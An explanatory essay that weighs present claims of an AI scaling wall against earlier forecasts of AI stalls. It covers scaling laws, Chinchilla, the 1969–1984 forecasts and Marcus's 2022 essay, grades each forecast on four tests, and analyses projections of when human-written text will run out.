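# Present claims of an AI scaling wall, judged by how earlier stall forecasts fared

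## What scaling is and what a claimed wall says

Scaling means improving an AI system by increasing the computing power, text or model size used to train or run it. It has been the main method behind large language models, the systems that power chatbots such as ChatGPT, since researchers found around 2020 that its gains follow regular curves. A "scaling wall" is the point at which some people forecast that the method will stop working. They differ widely on what exactly will stop, and telling their claims apart requires knowing where the resources go and what gains they produce.

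### Where the compute goes

Developers count computing work, or compute, in FLOP: floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. They spend it in three places.

Pretraining comes first and has usually taken the largest share of the compute. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the model works through an enormous body of text, repeatedly predicting the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token a little more probable. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates that one token equals about 0.8 of an English word. The resulting model, called a base model, has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning from prediction alone, though it may use them unreliably when asked a question.

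The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check. In the experiments in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the model wrote 16 attempts at each mathematics problem and a checker scored them. The training algorithm then compared each score with the average of the 16, making above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. Khatri and colleagues credit RL with many of today's most important abilities, including extended reasoning before an answer and using tools to carry out multi-step tasks.

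Inference means running the finished model. Inference scaling means using more compute on each use, most often by letting the model write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. Performance typically rises by the same amount each time the number of reasoning tokens is multiplied by a given factor. Unlike the cost of training, the cost of inference recurs with every question.

A developer can trade RL against inference to some extent. But *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, argues that RL also opens up tasks that the earlier model could not have done with any amount of extra thinking time.

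### Log-perplexity, on one sentence

To judge a base model, developers measure how well it predicts text that was not in its training data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the usual measure, log-perplexity, with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Take each word as one token. Suppose that after "I" the model gives "really" a probability of 0.10, that after "I really" it gives "like" 0.40, and that after "I really like" it gives "chocolate" 0.05. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these numbers:

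$$\frac{-\ln 0.10-\ln 0.40-\ln 0.05}{3}=\frac{2.30+0.92+3.00}{3}\approx 2.07$$

Raising *e* to this power gives the perplexity, about 7.9, so the model's average uncertainty was about the same as in a choice among eight equally likely tokens. If the model had given "chocolate" a probability of 0.10, the log-perplexity would have been 1.84. A lower log-perplexity is better, and zero would mean certainty about every token. Researchers also call log-perplexity cross-entropy or pretraining loss. It depends on the test text and on how the software splits that text into tokens, so different companies' figures are not directly comparable.

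### The pretraining scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the loss to the resources spent. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, established that such formulas hold over many orders of magnitude. The version in general use comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text:

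$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

*L* is the loss of the trained model, *N* is its number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens it was trained on. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not wholly predictable. *A/N^a* is the loss added by the model's finite size, and *B/D^b* is the loss added by the finite amount of training text. Researchers estimate the constants *E*, *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* from experiments.

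Size and text together also fix the cost. To process one token, a model performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, hence 2*N* operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again. Training therefore costs roughly 6*N* operations per token, and the whole run costs

$$C \approx 6ND$$

When *C* is fixed, a larger model must be trained on less text, so reaching the lowest loss requires balancing model size against the amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best balance is about 20 tokens per parameter, and training at that ratio is called compute-optimal. They tested the rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly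 every test.

Hoffmann's rule matters to the argument about text because it requires data to grow faster with compute than Kaplan and colleagues had advised. They recommended putting most new compute into model size, with data growing only as *C* to the power 0.27. Under Hoffmann's rule, data grows as the square root of *C*, so a thousandfold increase in compute requires 32 times as much text instead of 6 times as much.

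The formula's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter is fairly solid, but its exact constants are less so, and they are specific to one kind of model and one collection of text. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit and found that Hoffmann's published constants were wrong because the fitting software had stopped too early. Those constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, in line with the model that Hoffmann's team built. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, then found parameter counts in the original work that disagreed by up to 15.2%, but showed that the ratio hardly changes whichever count one uses.

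The corrected constants (*E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, *a* = 0.3478, *b* = 0.3658) give the predicted loss after each tenfold increase in compute, starting from Chinchilla and keeping to 20 tokens per parameter. The lower rows are extrapolations far beyond the models used in the fit.

| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | |
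| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.035 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.863 | 0.023 |

Each step costs ten times as much as the one before and brings about two thirds of the improvement.

Many developers deliberately depart from the ratio of 20. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, it is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget, and a company that will serve a model to millions of people must also budget for running it. Running a model takes about 2*N* operations per token. An answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning from a model of Chinchilla's size therefore takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, and roughly 420 million such answers use as much compute as the whole training run. Training a smaller model on far more text, known as overtraining, can reduce the total.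 *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the ratio in current practice as high as 2,000 tokens per parameter. At Chinchilla's training budget, that would mean 7 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens. The formula gives this model a loss of 2.031, which is worse than Chinchilla's by about as much as a tenfold increase in compute would have improved it. Each use would take a tenth as much compute, but training would require ten times as much text.

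### Three meanings of "wall"

Someone who claims that AI scaling has hit a wall may mean that an input has stopped growing, that each additional unit of input yields less improvement, or that capability has stopped improving. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

The first possibility is that an input stops growing. If the text stays at 1.4 trillion tokens while the model grows without end, the size penalty shrinks towards zero but the text penalty doesn't change, so the loss never falls below about 1.892. Growing the model and the text together would pass that level at around sixty times Chinchilla's compute. Kaplan and colleagues had already observed in 2020 that returns fall off quickly when either size or data stays fixed while the other rises. Such a limit is a serious problem for anyone who keeps to the same recipe, but another recipe might get more out of the same text.

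Each further increase in scale has brought a smaller gain since the first measurements, because loss follows a power law, which has diminishing returns from the start. In Kaplan's fits, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss would take about 10,000 times as many parameters, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). Halving it through compute, where Kaplan's exponent is 0.050, would take about a million times as much. The curves became so influential because they were regular enough for developers to predict the result of an expensive run from several cheap ones. A disappointing gain is therefore evidence of a wall only if it falls short of what the curve predicted, or if the next tenfold increase in scale costs more than anyone will pay for the improvement.

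Such a shortfall is possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the scaling law as a local empirical model whose slope can change from one experimental regime to another, and no theorem guarantees that results from the next tenfold increase will fall on the line.

RL's curve has a different shape. Developers usually measure its progress as a pass rate, which cannot exceed 100%, so some flattening is inevitable. Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The height of the plateau varied with the training recipe, so a plateau in one run is specific to that recipe and that set of problems. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the plateau typically appears only late, beyond the reach of most RL runs with limited compute, and until then a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits well.

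A capability slowdown is a fall in the rate at which the best systems improve, and it is harder to read off any of these curves because a base model's loss alone is a poor guide to capability. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed log-perplexity in 2026 as a common yardstick for the industry, but he acknowledged that reasoning in writing before answering greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its log-perplexity. Small differences in loss can also go with large differences in performance. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss was only about 0.026 below Gopher's, but Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Pachocki expects ever smaller gains in perplexity to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. This is a conjecture, since he does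 not know where the floor is and concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

An input limit may or may not cause a capability slowdown. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration in overall capability to roughly the period when developers turned towards reasoning models and RL. The timing does not prove that this turn caused the acceleration, but one would not expect it if progress depended on pretraining alone.

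### The four present claims

Four claims of a wall are current, the last of them covering two resources.

- Public human-written text will run out, because the datasets that developers use for training grow much faster than people write.
- Larger pretraining runs no longer bring enough improvement to justify their cost.
- RL made fast progress only because it started from very little compute, and further gains of the same size will soon need impractical amounts.
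- Electricity or money will give out before developers can build the computing centres that further scaling requires.

The most careful people making these claims often assert less than readers assume. Villalobos and colleagues argue that human text cannot sustain scaling beyond this decade, but they add in the same paper that synthetic data, transfer from other kinds of data and more efficient learning might keep progress going. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord writes in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that the scaling-up of pretraining "stalled out", and then describes RL as the trend that replaced it. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he forecasts that most further gains from RL will have to come from longer reasoning at higher running costs, which would affect who pays for them and when.

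Each claim of a wall is first a claim about an input, and concluding that AI progress will halt in general takes a separate argument. Whether earlier forecasts of an AI stall proved right depended largely on that argument. Those forecasts suggest checking whether a claim specifies a measurable cause, covers only the methods that cause affects, includes a date, and accounts for the costs and returns of deployment.

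## Four tests from earlier forecasts of an AI stall

Forecasts that AI is about to stall are nearly as old as the field. The best-known early ones came from a philosopher's attacks on the field in 1965 and 1972, a committee on machine translation in 1966, a book about neural networks in 1969, a review for Britain's main science funder in 1973, and a conference panel in 1984. Several of these forecasters judged the programs of their day correctly but were wrong about the ones that followed, sometimes in the same work. The four tests come from comparing the claims that held up with those that failed.

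### A cause that others can check

The perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s, is the ancestor of today's neural networks. In its simplest form it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that machines of this kind cannot compute some quite simple functions, however long they train. The smallest example is a machine that should answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. If the weights are *w₁* and *w₂* and the threshold is *t*, the four possible inputs impose four conditions:

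$$0\le t,\qquad w_1>t,\qquad w_2>t,\qquad w_1+w_2\le t$$

The two middle conditions give *w₁* + *w₂* > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* ≥ *t*, so *w₁* + *w₂* > *t*. This violates the last condition, so no choice of weights works. A 1969 forecast that larger machines of the same design would keep failing at this task would still be right.

A second layer removes the obstacle. An intermediate unit *h* switches on only when both inputs are on, and the final unit outputs yes when *x₁* + *x₂* − 2*h* exceeds 0.5. Minsky and Papert knew that layered networks could do more, but nobody then had a good way to train them. They also wrote that in their "intuitive judgment" the extension to several layers would prove sterile, though they had no theorem to show it. Enthusiasm for neural networks cooled for over a decade, until researchers in the mid-1980s learned to train several layers at once by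 passing the error backwards through the network. Even Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of neural networks, calls the old doubts "unduly pessimistic" in his Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022).

A reader in 1969 could have told the two claims apart without knowing how either would turn out. Minsky and Papert gave a reason for the first that anyone could check line by line, but offered only their judgement for the second.

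### Which methods the cause governs

A forecaster can identify a real cause and still go wrong by applying it too widely. In 1972 the head of Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, for an outsider's view of AI. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and the Council published his survey, *Artificial Intelligence*, in 1973. The AI pioneer John McCarthy remarked in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill named many authors but cited no specific papers. Lighthill traced much of the field's disappointment to one general cause, the "combinatorial explosion".

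In chess, for example, a player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that looks six half-moves ahead faces 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, sequences. Every further half-move multiplies the number by 35, so a computer a thousand times faster can search only about two half-moves further. Lighthill reported that in automated theorem proving this kind of growth rapidly cancelled any advantage from faster machines, and that programs got round it only where people had supplied detailed knowledge of the problem. He was right about programs that search blindly through combinations, and the same growth still limits them.

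Terry Winograd of MIT had just written a program that could converse in English about blocks on an imaginary table-top. Lighthill thought the combinatorial explosion would also make it very hard to extend this program to a much wider range of subjects. He thought a program could learn to recognise words from many speakers only if the vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits. But a network that learns from examples doesn't list the combinations. Covering more subjects has taken larger models and more text, though the amounts needed grow far more slowly than the number of possible combinations.

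The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus overreached in a similar way. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) and *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that human skill rests on practical know-how and a sense of context that nobody can write down as explicit rules. This held up well as a forecast about rule-based programs, whose builders struggled for decades to write down common sense, but much less well as a forecast about computers in general. A chess program beat Dreyfus himself in 1967, and another beat the world champion in 1997. Neural networks now learn much unwritten know-how from examples, so the obstacle he described, even if real, never applied to them. Dreyfus protested that in 1965 he was only describing the programs of the day.

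### A date and an event

Lighthill's survey also contains a claim that held because he put a date on it. He reported that those who had studied the work generally thought it unrealistic to expect highly generalised systems that could handle a large body of knowledge by learning or organising themselves "in the 20th century". He refused to speculate beyond that. The century ended without such a system, but the claim would now look like a blunder if he had left out the date.

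Elsewhere Lighthill gave no date. He wrote that the recognition of handwritten characters "appears completely out of reach" and that the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". A reader in 1985 could not tell whether these judgements had already failed or still had time to run. By 1997, the end of the 25 years Lighthill had set out to survey, banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques and shops were selling software that took continuous dictation.

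He had some reason to be impatient. Respected scientists had written to him in 1972 that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with knowledge on a human scale, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Those forecasts also had dates, so we can tell that they were wrong.

### What use costs and who pays

The US government had been supporting research on machine translation for about a decade when the National Academy of Sciences set up an advisory committee on it, ALPAC, in 1964. Four years earlier, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had offered a proof that fully automatic, high-quality translation was not feasible (Hutchins 1999). His example was "The box was in the pen". A translator has to know that a box fits inside a child's playpen and not inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program could work this out, but language models now do so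 routinely.

The committee agreed with his diagnosis but focused mostly on price and demand. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defines machine translation as turning machine-readable text into useful text without human translation or editing, and concludes that for general scientific text none was "in immediate prospect". After eight years of work, a Georgetown University project needed human editors to make its output usable, and the edited version took slightly longer and cost more than an ordinary translation. In one test, people reading unedited machine translations of Russian physics were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Editing narrowed the gaps to 11% and 13%.

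The committee then looked at demand for translation. Federal agencies paid $9 to $66 per thousand words, for a total of about $13 million a year. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract but used only about 300 in an average month. The committee was puzzled that anyone would spend substantial sums to mechanise "a small and already economically depressed industry" with fewer than 5,000 workers. It wanted less money spent on quick results in translation, while its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, recommended $2.5 to $3 million a year for basic research on computers and language.

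The forecast held on its own terms. Hutchins (2014) writes that ALPAC brought a virtual end to machine-translation research in the United States for over a decade, though many condemned the committee as biased and short-sighted. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, adds that the public and other scientists took away a cruder message, that machine translation was hopeless. The field did change in the 1990s, through a different method. Prószéky, in *Almost fifty years after the (first?) ALPAC report*, credits the change to the arrival of large collections of text. Pierce partly anticipated this in 1966, when he warned that small-scale experiments on language had been seriously deceptive and that researchers could address the real problems only above a certain scale of grammar, dictionary and text.

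Lighthill adopted ALPAC's verdict but not the figures behind it. In 1972 he wrote that no later development had changed that verdict and that the outlook was poor for translation programs versatile enough to be commercially valuable. By then the US Air Force had been using a system called Systran on Russian texts for two years. The European Commission installed Systran in 1976 because it had more and more documents to translate. A buyer with far more pages than its translators can handle may pay for a rough translation, and a forecaster who judges only the quality of the output will miss that demand. ALPAC's figures could also go out of date, because they described demand in the early 1960s.

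### Grading a forecast

| Test | Met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named mechanism | The author states a cause that others can measure or prove, and explains how it would bring about the stall. | The author states a cause but no way to measure it, or leaves a gap between the cause and the stall. | The author offers poor results, a trend or a hunch, without a cause. |
| Paradigm scope | The author keeps the conclusion to the methods on which the cause acts, and says what lies outside it. | The author identifies those methods but leaves the boundary open, or goes past it in places. | The author concludes about AI as a whole or about every possible method, or has stated no cause that could set a boundary. |
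| Timing precision | The author gives a date or range, and an event by which anyone can judge the forecast. | The author gives one of the two. | The author gives neither ("soon", "may already"). |
| Deployment economics | The author compares what use costs with what it is worth to those who pay, and says whether money for further work will follow. | The author deals with cost, payers or returns, but doesn't compare them. | The author deals with none of these. |

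Three rules keep grading consistent. Graders grade what the author wrote at the time, based on the text and not the headline. They grade each claim separately, even when one person made several. When a claim falls between two grades, they give it the lower one.

The tests judge how well a forecast is made, but passing them does not by itself show that the forecast is true. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, told a conference that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, would do better within five years. His forecast fully meets the timing test because he gave an event and a date, but Marcus wrote in March 2022 that not a single radiologist had been replaced. A vague forecast can also turn out right, as the 1984 panel shows.

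### The 1984 warning

In the popular account, the 1984 warning by Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky is the most successful forecast of an AI stall. According to *AI winter* (2021), they warned the business community at that year's meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence that enthusiasm was out of control and disappointment would follow. Three years later, the billion-dollar AI industry began to collapse.

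*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the transcript, does not, however, list Minsky among the speakers. Drew McDermott of Yale opened with a worst case set five years ahead, in 1989. In it, the Pentagon's Strategic Computing programme fails because its autonomous vehicles don't run, the Japanese government abandons its rival "fifth generation" project, every start-up fails, and nobody can get money for anything connected with AI. This is the "AI winter" that later writers quote. Although the scenario had a date and several checkable events, McDermott went on to say that he did not think it very likely, "nor even a milder version of it".

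Schank, also of Yale, did think that trouble was coming. Large companies such as Xerox, Texas Instruments and Exxon were setting up AI groups, but there were too few trained people to fill them, and many of the recruits had read only one book. He predicted that the groups would produce less than their companies expected. Company presidents would complain to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense about the wasted millions, and research money would dry up. He also worried that young researchers were leaving science to build products.

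An outsider could have measured each link in this chain: the staff's training, their output, the companies' spending and the research budgets. Schank therefore meets the first test. He partly meets the test on scope. The cause he named affected corporate projects, most of which built expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), but he extended his conclusion to AI research in general without saying what might be unaffected. He gave no date or event. He partly meets the test on economics, because he identified who was paying and said what would exhaust their patience, but gave no figures.

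Nobody on the panel could have supplied the figures. An audience member asked which expert systems from the previous five years were an operational success. John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon, who had built the best-known one, for the Digital Equipment Corporation, listed several but admitted that he didn't know how much money they were saving. He was also the main sceptic about a crash. He argued that customers who expected too much would become better informed, and that they would keep paying as long as a fair share of systems worked.

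Ron Ohlander of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, made the forecast that came closest to events. He expected "some shakeout in machine areas" and among all the companies selling expert systems, in "the not too distant future", while the government kept up its funding. From 1987 the market collapsed for Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run the programming language used in most AI research. The usual explanation is that ordinary workstations had become fast enough to run the same software for much less. Ohlander limited the shakeout to machines and companies and said what lay outside it, so he meets the scope test that Schank only partly meets. He was wrong about government funding, since by most accounts DARPA cut its AI funding sharply in the late 1980s.

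Neither man named the cheap workstation, although comparing prices would have led them to it. The winter that followed affected expert systems more than AI as a whole. Neural networks were having their first major revival in 1986, as Marcus recalls from his student days.

### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

Marcus published his own forecast on 10 March 2022, when GPT-3 was the best-known language model. "We may already be running into scaling limits", he wrote, "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He argued that scale had improved the prediction of words, which he did not regard as comprehension, and that scaling laws were observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law about computer chips arguably had. He also argued that deep learning failed on cases unlike its training data. For example, a Tesla had not recognised a person holding a stop sign in the middle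 of the road. Finally, he pointed to research on models larger than GPT-3, which suggested that scaling was starting to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

He proposed combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, in which explicit rules operate on explicit codes, as in algebra or ordinary software. He pointed to a 2021 NetHack competition in which a purely symbolic program beat the best neural entries by three to one. The game generates a new dungeon each time.

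The essay partly meets the first test. Marcus gives a cause, that these systems interpolate between examples and struggle with novelty, but no quantity that would show how near the limit is. It also partly meets the second, since he exempts hybrid systems but moves between "GPT-3-like models", "scaling" and "deep learning" as if the same verdict applied to all three. It fails the test on timing because "may already" and "perhaps" commit him to no date. He had already written in *Deep Learning*, a 2018 critique, that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", much as he had anticipated in 2012. The essay partly meets the test on economics, because he notes that mistakes matter little in photo tagging and a great deal in driving, and that tens of billions invested in self-driving cars could come to nothing.

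Marcus's critics point to GPT-4, which OpenAI released a year after his forecast. A commenter on his newsletter argued that it was a significant advance over GPT-3. A more technical objection concerns one of the papers Marcus cited as evidence that scaling was faltering, the report on DeepMind's Gopher model. Later in the month of his forecast, the smaller Chinchilla outperformed Gopher. Some of the faltering therefore came from a poor division of the training budget between model size and training text, which developers could correct while scaling further.

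Marcus says the critics have misunderstood the claim. He told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can. If so, GPT-4 does not refute it. A reply in the newsletter exchange, apparently by Marcus, says that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had ridiculed him for making this claim and that Altman's more recent remarks are converging on his view. Marcus could also point out that developers have since turned to reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tools. He took the November 2024 press reports of a slowdown as vindication.

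How well Marcus's forecast has held up depends largely on what counts as a hybrid. His essay counts AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as one because it joined a neural network to a classical tree search. By that standard, a language model that writes a program, runs it and reads the result is also a hybrid, and Marcus deserves credit for expecting the combination to work. But the essay also forecasts that deep learning will be "only a tiny part" of what trustworthy AI needs. In today's systems, a neural network determines what to write and when to run it, and reinforcement learning is another way to use compute to train that network.

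The defence also narrows what he wrote. The essay says that scaling won't be enough for general intelligence, but also that returns may already be diminishing, including on reasoning, and its subtitle asks what it would take for AI "to make real progress". Later progress on reasoning contradicted him. The narrower claim, that bigger word-predictors would need something added, has held up well. If he had given a date and named an event in 2022, it would have been clear then which of the two claims he was prepared to be judged on.

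### How far to trust the tests

| Forecast | Mechanism | Scope | Timing | Economics | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALPAC: no useful unedited machine translation in immediate prospect (1966) | Met | Met | Partly | Met | Held for years |
| Minsky and Papert: networks with several layers will prove sterile (1969) | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Failed |
| Dreyfus: computers cannot acquire skills that resist explicit rules (1965, 1972) | Partly | Partly | Not met | Not met | Held for rule-based programs only |
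| Lighthill: no general learning systems in the 20th century (1973) | Met | Partly | Met | Partly | Held to its date |
| Schank: disappointed companies will turn funders against AI (1984) | Met | Partly | Not met | Partly | Broadly right, partly for other reasons |
| Ohlander: a shakeout in machines and expert systems, with government funding steady (1984) | Partly | Met | Not met | Partly | Right on industry, wrong on government |
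| Marcus: scaling is nearing its limits (2022) | Partly | Partly | Not met | Partly | Disputed |

Of the four tests, scope best matches how the forecasts turned out. The two forecasters who limited their claims to what their proposed cause affected did well, while those who claimed more were right about one kind of program and wrong about another. Timing has almost no relation to accuracy, but a stated timeframe lets other people check who was right.

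Seven forecasts is a small sample, and changing one or two grades would blur the pattern. Old predictions that compute would soon become unaffordable would add a few more, but they belong with the argument about revenue. All but one of the seven concern a field with little money and slow machines, where a handful of officials could end a line of research. This also makes the outcomes hard to interpret, because research that loses its funding will usually stall, whatever the merits of the argument against it. ALPAC was advising the agencies that paid for machine translation, and Lighthill was advising the council that paid for British AI. The overview in a web edition of the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) describes a massive loss of confidence among British academics and funders, which lasted almost a decade. A covering letter to ALPAC's findings shows that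 people at the Academy worried that the findings, read in isolation, might also end support for computational linguistics.

Hindsight is a worse problem, and it most affects the scope test, which seems to work best. We can now see that the combinatorial explosion does not apply to networks that learn from examples. But in 1973 no such network handled a large body of knowledge, and a fair grader might well have marked Lighthill's scope as "met". Anyone grading a present claim is in the same position. A partial remedy is to check whether the author argues for each extension, which a grader can see in the text, instead of whether the extension is correct. By that standard, the claim about networks with several layers would have failed in 1969, and Lighthill's would have been borderline.

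The tests also overlap. An author who states no cause can't pass on scope, since nothing sets the boundary, which is why Minsky and Papert's conjecture fails both tests. A measurable cause often lets an author give a date, because someone who knows the size of a stock and how fast people use it can calculate when it will run out. Passing all four tests is therefore weaker evidence than passing four independent tests, and adding the grades into a score would count the same strength twice.

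Finally, people remember these forecasts for their consequences or for the drama that followed. Most vague warnings that came to nothing have been forgotten, so the table probably makes vague forecasts look more reliable than they are. At the 1984 panel, for example, B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University told the audience to expect an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink a little without bursting. If the market for Lisp machines had declined gently, historians might now quote his phrase instead of McDermott's "winter", which McDermott himself didn't believe in.

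## The forecast that human-written text will run out

The claim about text is the easiest of the four to check, because the people who made it published estimates of how much text exists, how fast models use it and when it will run out, and later revised them. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, extrapolated the historical trend and forecast that language models would use up the supply of high-quality text in mid-2024 (median 2024.5, 90% interval 2023.5 to 2025.7). In 2024 they moved the date to about 2028.

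### The 2022 forecast

Villalobos and colleagues defined high-quality text as text that had already passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review for a scientific paper or years of correction for a Wikipedia article. Nobody can count all such text directly, so they started with the parts they could find figures for. Up to 170 million scientific papers, at about 6,000 words each, contained up to 1 trillion words. Digitised books added between 0.6 and 1.8 trillion, and public code between 0.3 and 4.2 trillion. Books, papers and code made up 30% to 50% of the collections that developers were then using, so the team scaled the total up proportionally. They estimated a stock of 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion, growing at 4% to 5% a year.

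In October 2022, the largest training set held about 2 trillion words, and training sets had been doubling in size roughly every 16 months. The stock of high-quality text was 4.5 times as large as that training set. At that rate, training sets would match the stock after 2.2 doublings, or 34 months, in August 2025. The team's probabilistic model put the date a year earlier, though August 2025 is just inside its interval. A second projection, which assumed that developers would train compute-optimally with whatever compute they could get, gave 2024.1. For low-quality text, which includes most of what people post online, the historical trend gave 2032.4.

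The forecast projected demand well but underestimated supply. Training sets outgrew the 2022 estimate of the entire high-quality stock almost on schedule. In April 2024 Meta released Llama 3, which it had trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words. But training sets kept growing, and a year later Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens.

### Why the stock grew almost thirtyfold

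In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues estimated the effective stock of public human text at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. The effective stock is the amount of text after adjusting for quality and repeated use. The 2022 estimate of 9 trillion words is about 11 trillion tokens, so the estimate rose about 27-fold in under two years.

Two findings by other researchers explain most of the rise. In 2022 the team had assumed that a good training set needs a large share of curated material such as books and papers. Experiments in 2023 indicated that web text alone could do better if developers filtered it carefully. Web text is far more plentiful, which raised the stock about fivefold. Other experiments found that a model can read the same text several times without much loss, which raised it by a further factor of two to five. Together the two corrections give

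$$11\times 5\times(2\ \text{to}\ 5)\approx 110\ \text{to}\ 280\ \text{trillion tokens}$$

This falls a little short of 300 trillion, but the team estimated the size of the web afresh instead of multiplying the old number. They used 100 words that ranged from common to rare. If a word appears on one page in a thousand in a large sample of web pages, and Google reports 250 million results for it, then Google's index holds roughly 250 billion pages. The median estimate across the 100 words was 250 billion, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. That twelvefold range does not include the uncertainty about which pages are worth training on.

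New writing will add little to this stock. The team found that the size of Google's index had fluctuated around a steady level for a decade, perhaps because old pages disappear about as fast as new ones arrive.

Private text is a larger reserve. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Facebook alone holds around 100 trillion tokens, and that private platforms and messaging apps could bring the raw total to 3,000 trillion. They doubted that developers would use much of it, because training on private messages would seriously violate people's privacy, the quality is probably low, and the text is split among rival companies. Even using it would delay the bottleneck by only about a year and a half.

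### From a stock to a date

Tripling the stock delays its full use by only a year and a half because demand grows exponentially. That delay implies that training sets roughly double every year. Llama 3, released in April 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the effective stock. Training sets would need 4.3 doublings to grow from that size to the full stock, which at one doubling a year would happen around August 2028. The team also arrived at 2028, by combining the historical trend with a projection of training compute. Their 80% interval for full use of the stock runs from 2026 to 2032.

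The growth rate of demand matters at least as much as the size of the stock. Epoch AI estimates that language datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 a year over the long run, and at that pace the same twentyfold gap would close in the summer of 2026. If demand only doubles each year, even a stock of 1,000 trillion tokens would postpone the date by less than two years.

The stock also sets a limit on compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a model with 15 trillion parameters, and training it would take

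$$C=6ND=6\times(1.5\times10^{13})\times(3\times10^{14})=2.7\times10^{28}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Villalobos and colleagues give 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, almost twice as much. Their figure corresponds to a training set of about 400 trillion tokens in 2028, for which the same formula gives 4.8 × 10²⁸. Growth from 300 to 400 trillion tokens in four years would be about 7% a year, the rate the 2022 paper gave for all language data. Compute rises with the square of the data, so a third more text allows nearly 80% more compute. For the same reason, the tenfold interval on the stock becomes a hundredfold interval on compute, from 3 × 10²⁷ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

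All of this assumes compute-optimal training. Overtraining by a factor *k* means using 20*k* tokens per parameter, so that *N* = *D*/20*k*. Putting this into *C* = 6*ND* gives the text needed for a fixed amount of compute:

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{20k\,C}{6}}$$

The amount of text needed therefore rises with the square root of the overtraining factor, *k*. Overtraining by 5 times requires 2.2 times as much text, and overtraining by 100 times requires 10 times as much. If demand doubles every year, text would run out 1.2 and 3.3 years earlier than 2028, respectively. The team projected 2027 and 2025.

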